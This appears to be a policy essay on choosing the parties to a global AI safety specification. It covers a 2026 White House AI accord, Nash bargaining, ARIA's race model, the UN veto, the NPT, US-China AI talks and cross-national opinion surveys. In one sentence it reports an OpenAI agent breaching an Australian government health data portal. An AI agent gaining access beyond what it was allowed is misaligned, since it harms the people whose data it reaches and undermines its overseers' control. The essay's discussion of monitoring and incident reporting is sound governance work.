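On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now his administration's term for AI). The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They accepted four layers of control:

- internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems
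- an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the whole process.

The accord isn't a safety specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't formally define harm or set a tolerated probability of it. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so one company could pass an audit that another would fail.

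The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It may have some indirect legal effect, because American regulators can sometimes punish companies that deceive customers with public promises, as they have over privacy policies. The text also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

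No civil-society group, Chinese company or other government signed the AI Responsibility Accord. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, as well as the companies, and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These groups will be able to give evidence only after the companies have agreed their own commitments with the president.

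CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the companies accepted when they met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards. The board committees "will aim" to meet about compliance by 31 January as well.

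## The case for seating by power

The six companies that signed the White House accord were included because an agreement on American AI would mean little without them. They did not have to show that they represented anybody. Realists about international politics would apply a similar test to a worldwide safety specification, giving seats to all who could wreck the agreement, on terms good enough to keep them in it.

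### Agreements without a police force

No court can make the United States or China keep a treaty, so each will keep it only while that looks better than breaking it. Suppose five countries could each train an AI system that the specification forbids. If four comply and the fifth does not, the forbidden system still exists, and the four have given up whatever they would have gained from it. The votes of the other 188 members of the United Nations would not change this. Realists conclude that all five need a seat and must gain enough from the agreement to make cheating unattractive.

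How many countries have to agree depends on how the agreement is enforced. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted its members' trade in those chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive. China and India joined only after the members promised in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out.

A similar approach to AI might use chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. If the countries in that supply chain withheld chips from anyone who rejected the specification, the agreement might survive without the consent of a country that has no chip industry. But it would need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have much less power to wreck an agreement that relies on inspecting data centres instead. And if an ordinary computer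 could run the forbidden system, almost anyone could break the agreement, so choosing parties by their power to wreck it would no longer produce a short list.

### Power that nobody earned

A country may be able to wreck an agreement because it has cheap electricity, a large population or a head start in making chips. None of these is an obvious reason to let it choose the risks that other people face. If each person's interests count the same, power that a party has no right to should not give it a larger say.

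John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. He was criticising the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's solution to an example in which Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet within earshot of each other. Both dislike playing at the same time, but Matthew prefers the noise to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thought that tolerating noise does not entitle Matthew to more evenings. An AI developer that minds a catastrophe less than its neighbours do would have the same advantage over them.

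A realist can accept all this, because the realist argument is about which agreements will last, not what anyone deserves. People who want everybody to count equally also have reason to care whether an agreement lasts, since it protects nobody if it collapses.

But terms that rest on threats may not last either. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier imagines masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, because the masters no longer have to force the slaves to work and the slaves are no longer whipped. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. A country that accepted bad terms on AI because it was behind would have a similar reason to abandon them if it caught up.

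### What a good fallback buys

A small calculation helps to show how much inequality the realist argument supports. Suppose A and B can divide one unit of benefit if they agree. Without a deal, A would get 0.4 and B nothing. If A's share is x, the Nash bargaining solution picks the x that maximises

$$(x-0.4)(1-x)$$

The slope of this expression is 1.4 − 2x, which is zero at x = 0.7, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. Each gains 0.3 over its fallback. If both fallbacks were zero, each party would get 0.5. A gets 0.2 more than that because of its better fallback, although it never has to use that fallback.

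But A would also gain from an equal split, because 0.5 is more than 0.4. B does not need to give A 0.7 to make the deal worth keeping. Power rules out an equal split only when A's fallback is above 0.5:

| A's fallback | Nash solution (A, B) | Most equal split that leaves neither worse off (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |
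| 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 |

Whose consent is needed is therefore a separate question from how much each party gets. A's power gives the others a reason to seek its consent and to leave it no worse off than it would be under its fallback. In practice, they might offer A slightly more to give it a reason to stay. Someone who accepts this reasoning can still want to divide the rest as equally as possible.

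A might refuse the equal split and hold out for 0.7. Whether that would work depends partly on what A earns during the talks. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes income that a party receives during the talks from an alternative that it can take only by walking out. Income during the talks makes waiting easier for A, so it raises A's share, as in the calculation above. An alternative worth 0.4 makes no difference if A would otherwise get 0.5, because nobody will believe A's threat to leave. An AI developer that keeps building while diplomats negotiate has income during the talks. Pausing development until the talks end could therefore lead to more equal terms.

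Parties can also change each other's fallbacks on purpose. Suppose A could lower B's fallback to −0.4 by lowering its own by 0.1. The Nash solution would then give A 0.85, even though both parties would be worse off if the talks failed. This is the kind of advantage Rawls had in mind. One remedy, close to Gauthier's view, is to calculate each fallback as if the parties had left each other alone. A party that has already made the threat will probably dislike that rule, but it may accept the result if it still does better than with no deal.

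### The two players in ARIA's model

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) includes a mathematical model of when powerful actors would accept a slower, safer path. Each of two players chooses between "safe design" and "mainstream" development. A player who chooses safe design commits to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute risk period is over. The scale runs from 0 for an accident to 1 for winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned. The main assumptions are:

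- **Accidents:** the probability is 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with safe design.
- **The race:** a player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins 5 per cent of the time. Players who make the same choice have equal chances.
- **Losing:** the loser to an aligned mainstream system keeps 10 per cent of the winner's value. The loser to a safe design keeps at least 99 per cent, because ARIA assumes that such a system would be "multilateralist".
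- **Delay:** the safe path takes ten years, during which it yields 16.9 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. With later years discounted at 5.33 per cent a year, it keeps about 66 per cent of the total value.

These assumptions give each player the following expected payoffs:

| Player's own choice | Other player chooses safe design | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
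| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is almost entirely the product of a 95 per cent chance of winning the race and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. The rest comes from the small chance of losing to a rival who shares.

If each player expects the other to choose safe design, neither wants to switch, because 0.66 is more than 0.51. If each expects the other to race, both will race, because 0.28 is more than 0.08. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show how the game can change with the decision. Deciding whether to build them can be a Prisoner's Dilemma if an armed country can take what it wants from an unarmed one, but deciding whether to use them may be a Stag Hunt when their use would destroy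 both sides.

Players in a Stag Hunt still need to trust each other. On ARIA's numbers, a player does better by choosing safe design only if it is at least about 57 per cent confident that the other will too. This gives both players a reason to want talks and ways to check on each other.

The result also depends heavily on the 50 per cent accident figure, which ARIA chose as the "least confident" estimate rather than basing it on evidence about AI systems. If both players put the risk below about 34 per cent and nothing else changed, a player would gain more by racing against a safe rival than from joint safety, and the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. This threshold is lower for more patient players, falling to about 9 per cent at the 1 per cent discount rate that ARIA uses in a separate sensitivity check.

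The players' beliefs about the safe path matter just as much. Dalrymple said the perception at the time was that safe AI would take 30 years of work and deliver 3 per cent of unrestricted AI's economic value. On those figures, joint safety is worth about 0.23 to each player, less than the 0.28 from a race, so neither would want the deal even if somebody could enforce it. The programme originally aimed to change that perception, which is a way to get powerful players' consent without giving them a larger share.

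Dalrymple's model has two "strategic players", labelled only A and B. They could be governments or companies, as long as each has a real chance of winning the race. In 2026 the obvious candidates are the United States and China, or the leading developers in each. The model includes payoffs only for these two players. If an accident killed everyone in Tuvalu, those deaths would not be counted separately, and the assumption about sharing applies only to the loser of the race.

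The players in the model are also equally strong. If A would instead win an all-out race 80 per cent of the time, A's payoff from racing would rise to 0.41 and B's would fall to 0.14, but both would still prefer 0.66. So even a clear leader could accept equal terms, if it took the risk of an accident as seriously as ARIA did.

### The Security Council veto

The founders of the United Nations gave extra powers to the states they thought it could not do without. Under its Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), China, Britain and France. Many smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco in 1945. They gave way after Tom Connally, an American senator, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of their delegates to show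 that defeating the veto would mean losing the Charter.

The five had good evidence for the veto. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, a great power could not block a finding against itself. The League's Assembly voted 42 to 1 in February 1933 to reject Japan's conquest of Manchuria, and Japan gave notice of withdrawal the next month. Germany left the same year and Italy in 1937. The United States never joined. None of the UN's five permanent members has left, though the veto is surely only one reason.

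The drawback is that the Security Council can do very little when a permanent member is the problem. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 11 of the 15 members supported a resolution against the invasion, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The United States has repeatedly used its veto to protect Israel. If a state with a veto over an AI specification ran a forbidden system, it could block the order to switch the system off. Letting states refuse to join would be much less damaging than letting them stop everyone else from acting.

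The veto has also outlasted the balance of power that produced it. India, the most populous country, has no permanent seat, and neither does any African country. African governments have asked for at least two permanent seats, with vetoes for as long as the veto exists. But any amendment to the Charter needs the approval of all five permanent members, who so far have agreed to add only temporary seats. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which may embarrass the member that cast it but does not overrule the veto.

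AI power could shift much faster than military power did after 1945. If today's leading AI states were given seats with no time limit, they could still be blocking changes long after others had overtaken them. A seat based on power should at least end when its holder loses that power, and ending it should not require the holder's consent.

### Two classes of nuclear state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as a country that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify are the same five that have vetoes in the Security Council. They promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear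 technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have done a lot of good. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa dismantled its weapons before joining in 1991. Some of the credit belongs to American protection of countries such as Germany and Japan.

The system has also caused resentment. India never joined, and in 1998, the year it carried out nuclear tests, the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. American and Russian stockpiles are far below their Cold War peak, but the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons, and many other members think the five have broken their side of the bargain.

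In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it or agreed to give up a warhead under it. Realists can fairly cite it as an example of what happens when weak countries write rules for strong ones, though it may still affect public opinion.

A system that rewards power also gives countries a reason to acquire it. If any state that could train a frontier AI model got a seat, some would train one for that purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date was meant to prevent this kind of incentive, because a country that tested a bomb later could not gain the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The date did not work perfectly, because in 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. India got many of the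 benefits of membership while keeping its bombs.

An AI agreement could copy the cut-off date, but it would probably cause the same resentment. Countries excluded by the date would want something in return, such as access to the approved systems. They would want it on a timetable that somebody could check, since the promise to disarm had no deadline.

### Washington and Beijing

The closest current example of seating by power in AI is a series of talks between the United States and China. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported a first dialogue shortly before the two presidents met in Washington in September 2026. The governments then announced further exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called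 them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful groundwork for a specification, since the two countries can hardly agree on a tolerated probability of harm if they measure it differently, but it would still leave them far from agreeing on that probability.

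Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this rule both to "any military decisions" and to "major" operations. The second wording could leave out many drone strikes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account, in which Xi called for the much broader aim of keeping AI under human control.

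Realists should doubt that such an understanding will hold by itself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. A commander who approves every recommendation within two seconds would arguably satisfy the agreement, and the other side would find it very hard to know this was happening.

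It is also unclear how much regulation Trump wants. He said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres outside China. China's government objected, and the dispute was still unresolved after the leaders met (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The restrictions probably worsen China's fallback, whatever their purpose. In the Nash calculation, lowering one party's fallback by 0.2 moves 0.1 of the benefit to the other party.

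That works only if both sides recognise the change. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe that it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If America expects 0.6 of the benefit without a deal and China expects 0.5, no division can satisfy both, because the shares add up to more than 1. This is true even if one side is badly mistaken. McGuire suggested that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

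The incident channel would require much less of each government, and both would benefit from avoiding a war that neither intended. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. But incidents also affect countries outside the talks. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not entitle Australians to a warning.

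## Whether the choice of parties changes the specification

The dispute over who the parties should be would matter much less if individuals, nations and organizations all chose the same specification, and on some questions they probably would. But the choice of parties can also decide the result even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose the world consists of three countries that have to agree on how much risk of disaster to tolerate from a shared AI system. The options are a strict limit of 1 in 10,000 and a loose one of 1 in 1,000. Country A has 900 people, 60 per cent of whom want the strict limit. Country B has 60 people and country C has 40, and in each 30 per cent want the strict limit.

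If each person has one vote, the strict limit wins by 570 to 430. If each state has one vote and every government follows the majority of its people, the loose limit wins by 2 to 1, although B and C together have only a tenth of the population.

Now suppose A breaks up into three countries of 300 people, each with the same mix of opinion. There are now five states, and the strict limit wins 3 to 2. If A instead breaks up along political lines, all 300 people in one new country might want the strict limit, while only 120 want it in each of the other two. The loose limit then wins 4 to 1. In both cases, 540 of the 900 people want the strict limit, as they did before the break-up.

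Organizations raise the same difficulty. If the only parties are three AI firms that want the loose limit and two campaign groups that want the strict one, the loose limit wins by 3 to 2. If two more campaign groups with the same view get seats, the strict limit wins by 4 to 3. It wins whether the new groups speak for thousands of people whom nobody had consulted or are the same few activists under new names.

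### Bargaining does not remove the problem

A majority vote gives one side everything, so it is natural to hope that a bargain would depend less on the list of parties. Let x be how far a compromise goes towards the strict limit, from 0 for the loose limit to 1 for the strict one. Suppose that a parties value the compromise at x, b parties value it at 1 − x, and every party gets zero if there is no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of everyone's gains:

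$$x^a(1-x)^b$$

The product is largest where the slope of its logarithm, a/x − b/(1 − x), is zero. That gives

$$x=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The compromise therefore depends only on the share of parties that want the strict limit. If we assume that equal steps in x divide the tolerated risk by equal factors, an x halfway between the two limits corresponds to a tolerated risk of about 1 in 3,200.

| Parties | Strict : loose | Winner of a vote | Nash solution (x) | Tolerated risk |
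|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 570 : 430 | Strict | 0.57 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Three original states | 1 : 2 | Loose | 0.33 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Five states, A split into similar parts | 3 : 2 | Strict | 0.60 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Five states, A split along political lines | 1 : 4 | Loose | 0.20 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Three firms, two campaign groups | 2 : 3 | Loose | 0.40 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Three firms, four campaign groups | 4 : 3 | Strict | 0.57 | 1 in 3,700 |

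Unequal fallbacks would change these figures again. The bargain treats the losing side better than the vote does, because the limit never goes all the way to either end. But it also gives everyone a more constant reason to bring in allies, since every extra party moves the limit a little, while one more supporter of the strict limit would change nothing in the vote of all 1,000 people.

### Splitting and cloning

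A decision rule is sensitive to splitting if dividing one party into several with the same preferences can change the result. It is sensitive to cloning if adding a copy of an existing party can change the result. One vote per party is sensitive to both, and so is the Nash solution when all parties have equal weight.

Governments noticed long ago that the number of seats a territory gets depends on how it is divided into members. In 1944, during the negotiations to create the United Nations, the Soviet Union asked for a seat for each of its 16 republics. It settled for three, for itself, Ukraine and Byelorussia. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the same territory had 15 seats. Germany went from two seats to one when it reunified in 1990.

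A loss like Germany's can also occur in bargaining. If three people bargain over a dollar on equal terms, the Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them appoint a single negotiator, there are only two parties, and the pair gets half instead of two-thirds. The economist John Harsanyi called this the joint-bargaining paradox. The European Union avoids a similar loss of votes in the World Trade Organization, where it has as many votes as it has member states.

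Some rules are immune to cloning. If every party has a veto, adding a copy of a party changes nothing, because the original could already block the same options. The rule that maximises the smallest gain is also immune. In the three-country example, it gives x = 0.5 for any number of parties, as long as at least one party wants each limit. But it would still give 0.5 if 999 people wanted the strict limit and one person wanted the loose one, which most of the 999 would probably find absurd.

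Weighting each party by its size removes the advantage of splitting, because the parts together weigh as much as the whole did. If the governments of A, B and C bargain with weights of 900, 60 and 40, x is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 when A breaks up into similar states. This is still far from the 0.57 that comes from counting people, because A's government uses the weight of all 900 of its people, including the 360 who want the loose limit, to demand the strict one.

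Counting people has a practical advantage here. Someone might manage to register twice, but one person cannot become two, whereas an organization can often found another quite cheaply and may do so without fraud.

### An experiment on compromise

Sensitivity to the number of parties might be acceptable if people find the Nash solution fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people do by asking American adults to pick the best compromise between three groups of equal size. Each question offered three health proposals, each of which would help each group by a stated amount. The most useful questions were those on which the Nash product and the "utilitarian sum" (the total of the groups' gains) favour different proposals.

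In one of these questions, one proposal would save one group $1 on a medical visit and the other two groups $101 each. Another proposal would save each group $51. The first has the larger sum of savings, 203 against 153, but the second has a far larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

When participants saw only the numbers, they chose the Nash product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's in 37. Random guessing would have produced about 72 of each. When they also had charts, they chose the Nash product's proposal in 145 to 165 of 216 answers, depending on the chart. They chose it more often even with a chart that should have favored the sum, in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area.

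The charts seem to have made the task much easier. On control questions, where both rules favour the same proposal, participants without charts picked it in only 56 of 132 answers, perhaps because many struggled with the arithmetic. Moore and colleagues also found a strong preference for the Nash product over the rule that maximises the smallest gain.

This is fairly good evidence that many Americans dislike a compromise that leaves one group with almost nothing, even when the total is larger. It doesn't help much with choosing the parties, because the participants had no say in what the groups were. Suppose each of the two groups that would save $101 split into three, with everyone's savings unchanged. If all seven groups had equal weight, the Nash product would be higher for the proposal that leaves one group with $1, since 1 × 101⁶ is larger than 51⁷. Moore and colleagues' general formula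 avoids this by weighting groups by size. But the groups in their experiment were all the same size, so it is unclear whether people would accept that weighting.

### How much countries disagree about AI

In the three-country example, people and states reach different results because opinion in A differs from opinion in B and C. If every country had the same mix of views, each state would vote the way the world's people would. Surveys can measure, at least roughly, how much the mix really differs between countries.

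Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples of Americans. The share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life ran from 16 per cent in South Korea to 50 per cent in the United States and Italy. That sounds like a large difference between countries. But if each country counts equally, only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers lies between countries, and the other 96 per cent is between people in the same country. (The variance of the national shares is about 0.009. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer that 35 per cent of people give is about 0.227.)

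The same calculation gives about 2 per cent for whether AI needs regulation and about 7 per cent for whether people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The first result uses figures from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers 48,340 people in 47 countries. The second uses Ipsos figures for 30 countries in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, where trust ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 81 per cent in Singapore.

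Views on AI can differ widely within a country. In Israel, 46 per cent of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, but only 15 per cent of those aged 50 or over were. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports a similar political divide, in which people on the left tend to favour government oversight and people on the right are more supportive of industry self-regulation.

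The choice between people and states still matters. In the three-country example, it reverses the result even though, on the same calculation, only about 8 per cent of the variation lies between countries. A vote of states depends on which side of 50 per cent each country falls, so a difference of two points can change a state's vote if opinion is almost evenly divided, while a difference of 30 points between two countries may change nothing if both are on the same side.

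Some questions do divide countries by income. Pew Research Center surveyed 41,113 adults in 35 countries in 2026, again with separate samples of Americans. *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 55 per cent of adults in rich countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36 per cent in middle-income countries. Concern about AI in daily life differed less, at 40 and 31 per cent. A clause about automation might therefore divide states more than a general clause about caution. But a median of 34 per cent in the middle-income countries were unsure what AI would do to jobs, and 28 per cent had heard nothing about AI, so these countries' views could easily change.

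The choice of question can matter as much as the choice of people to answer it. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup also polled 37 countries and found positive feelings about AI more common than negative ones in 34 of them. Both findings can be true, since someone can enjoy using AI and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs. A negotiator would therefore cite Pew to argue for a strict specification or Gallup to argue for a loose one.

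### When the count changes a real answer

Pew has asked people in two different sets of countries whom they trust to regulate AI effectively. In 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. In 12 other places in 2026, most of them middle-income countries, China ranked first with a median of 43 per cent, followed by the United States with 35 and the EU with 34, according to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026).

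Events between the two surveys could explain part of that change. But Pew also found that people in middle-income countries tend to view China more favourably than people in rich countries do, so the difference in which countries were surveyed probably explains much of it. If the parties to a specification had to choose whether the EU or China would run the verifier, the result could well depend on which countries had seats.

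Voting and bargaining can also produce different results from the same opinions. Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. According to Stanford HAI's figures, majorities chose innovation in 18 countries and regulation in three: India, South Africa and Ireland. If each person counts equally, innovation wins with only about 54 per cent, because India has nearly half of the 21 countries' combined population.

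A vote would therefore favour innovation whether people or states were the parties, but the result of a bargain would depend on which they were. With x as the distance towards regulation, the formula from the three-country example gives x = 0.14 if the states are the parties and 0.46 if the people are. Protecting industries is a different aim from preventing a catastrophe, but the choice of parties could also change the probability of harm that they agree to tolerate.

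On one question in the Melbourne survey, counting by country and counting by person come close to giving opposite results. Respondents were asked whether current regulation, laws and safeguards were enough to make AI safe, and more than half agreed in only 12 of the 47 countries. Those 12 include India and China, where about 70 per cent agreed. Weighted by population, roughly 60 per cent of people across the 47 countries considered the current safeguards adequate. If each country supported the status quo only when a majority of its people did, a vote of countries would therefore reject it, even though a vote of individuals would keep it.

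The reversal depends on how people with no firm opinion are counted. If they abstain, 28 of the 47 countries lean towards calling the safeguards adequate, and states and people agree again. The answers are also weak evidence of considered views, because 83 per cent of respondents were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their own country. Stanford HAI adds that online surveys like this one can include too many young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. The results for India and Nigeria may therefore be too favourable. Some people in China may also be reluctant to criticise their government's rules.

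### Limits that nearly everyone wants

For some clauses, it would make little difference whether people or states voted. The Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults found that 79 per cent wanted companies to disclose when they use AI, a view common to all 30 countries. In the Melbourne survey, 88 per cent wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation. In every country, between 60 and 86 per cent supported international law and regulation for AI. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people in different countries had similar views about AI's risks.

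Protecting children is popular too. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, runs online discussions about AI called Global Dialogues. Seven rounds drew more than 6,000 people from 70 countries, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Of those asked, 87.4 per cent feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73.1 per cent wanted to discourage such attachment. The samples within each country are too small to show how much countries differ. An eighth round, described in the organization's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, had 1,041 participants from 64 countries, or about 16 per country.

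Agreement among people does not guarantee agreement among organizations. Even if 95 per cent of people wanted the strict limit, three firms could outvote two campaign groups. Bargaining could also produce different results for people and states even when their votes agree. If 80 per cent of people in each of A, B and C wanted the strict limit, a vote of people and a vote of states would both choose it, but the Nash solution would be 0.8 for people and 1 for states, because no government would argue for the other 20 per cent.

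People who agree that there should be a limit may still disagree about where to set it. In 46 of the 47 countries in the Melbourne survey, a majority said that AI needs regulation, yet in India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, a majority also thought there was already too much of it. Almost any set of parties would probably ban AI systems from helping anyone make a pathogen. The choice of parties is much more likely to affect how high a probability of a system breaking that ban they would tolerate.

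## Whether billions of people can be heard

If every human being is a party to the specification, somebody has to find out how much risk roughly eight billion people would tolerate. They speak thousands of languages, and most have never thought about the question.

### The size of the task

The interviews would be an enormous job, but not impossible. Half an hour with each of the world's roughly six billion adults comes to three billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 1.7 million interviewers. India used about 2.7 million people for its 2011 census.

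But a census mostly asks people things they already know. If a specification has ten clauses, each with two possible versions, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible specifications, and nobody can rank them all. Ten separate questions would be enough if people's views on each clause were independent, but their view on one clause would often depend on another. Someone might accept a looser limit on risk only if the definition of harm covers the loss of their job. People may also have no settled view about a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day, and might answer differently if the interviewer calls it "about once in 27 years".

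Computing a bargain from the answers is easy. Scoring 1,024 specifications for eight billion people takes about eight trillion steps, which one good computer could finish within a day. Mistakes in the data are a bigger problem, because the Nash product for a specification is zero if even one person's recorded gain is zero. If one record in a million is wrong, about 8,000 records will be wrong, and a few of them could rule out every specification.

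An online consultation would be much cheaper than interviews. But 2 billion people, or 24 per cent of humanity, are still offline, according to the ITU (2026). Some are small children who would be too young to vote, and the rest are disproportionately poor and rural. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the ITU's finding that 93 per cent of people use the internet in high-income countries but only 32 per cent in low-income countries, and 82 per cent in towns but 63 per cent in the countryside. Phone calls would not entirely solve the problem, since only 57 per cent of people aged 10 or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone.

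Leaving out people who are offline could change the result. If 55 per cent of people online and 30 per cent of people offline wanted a strict limit on risk, it would pass in an online vote even though only 49 per cent of all people wanted it. The organizers could give extra weight to internet users in poor countries, but those users are probably younger and richer than their offline neighbours, so they would represent them imperfectly.

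Four methods could replace eight billion interviews:

| Method | People who take part | Chance that a given adult takes part | Time each person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| World referendum | Up to 6 billion | Certain, if the vote reaches them | Minutes |
| Random sample | About 9,600 | About 1 in 600,000 | Usually under an hour |
| Citizens' assembly | 100 | About 1 in 60 million | Weeks |
| AI models of people | None | None | None |

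### A world referendum

A world referendum would put the same question to every adult and count every vote equally. India has shown that very large votes are possible. In its 2024 general election, about 640 million people voted at more than a million polling stations over six weeks. The world has only about six times as many adults as India has registered voters.

But India's government wanted that election to happen. Governments keep the electoral rolls and control the schools and halls where people vote, and many don't allow free elections on anything. People living under those governments have the most to gain from a vote that bypasses their rulers, but they are also the least likely to get one.

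A referendum also reduces each person's view to a choice between the options on the ballot. Suppose 40 per cent of voters want a tolerated probability of 1 in 1,000, 25 per cent want 1 in 10,000 and 35 per cent want 1 in 100,000, and everyone's second choice is the figure next to their own. If all three are on the ballot and the option with the most votes wins, the result is 1 in 1,000. But in a two-way vote, 1 in 10,000 beats 1 in 1,000 by 60 to 40 and 1 in 100,000 by 65 to 35. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore decide the result by choosing which options to include.

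The political scientist David Altman warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. In a world vote on AI, the companies that own the most persuasive models would also have a large stake in the result.

### A random sample

A sample can be surprisingly small. For a question with two possible answers, the 95 per cent margin of error for a random sample of n people is at most

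$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{n}}$$

Setting the margin of error to one percentage point gives n = 9,604. The size of the population hardly matters once it is large. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would need a sample of about 4,900 for the same precision, more than half the sample needed for the whole world.

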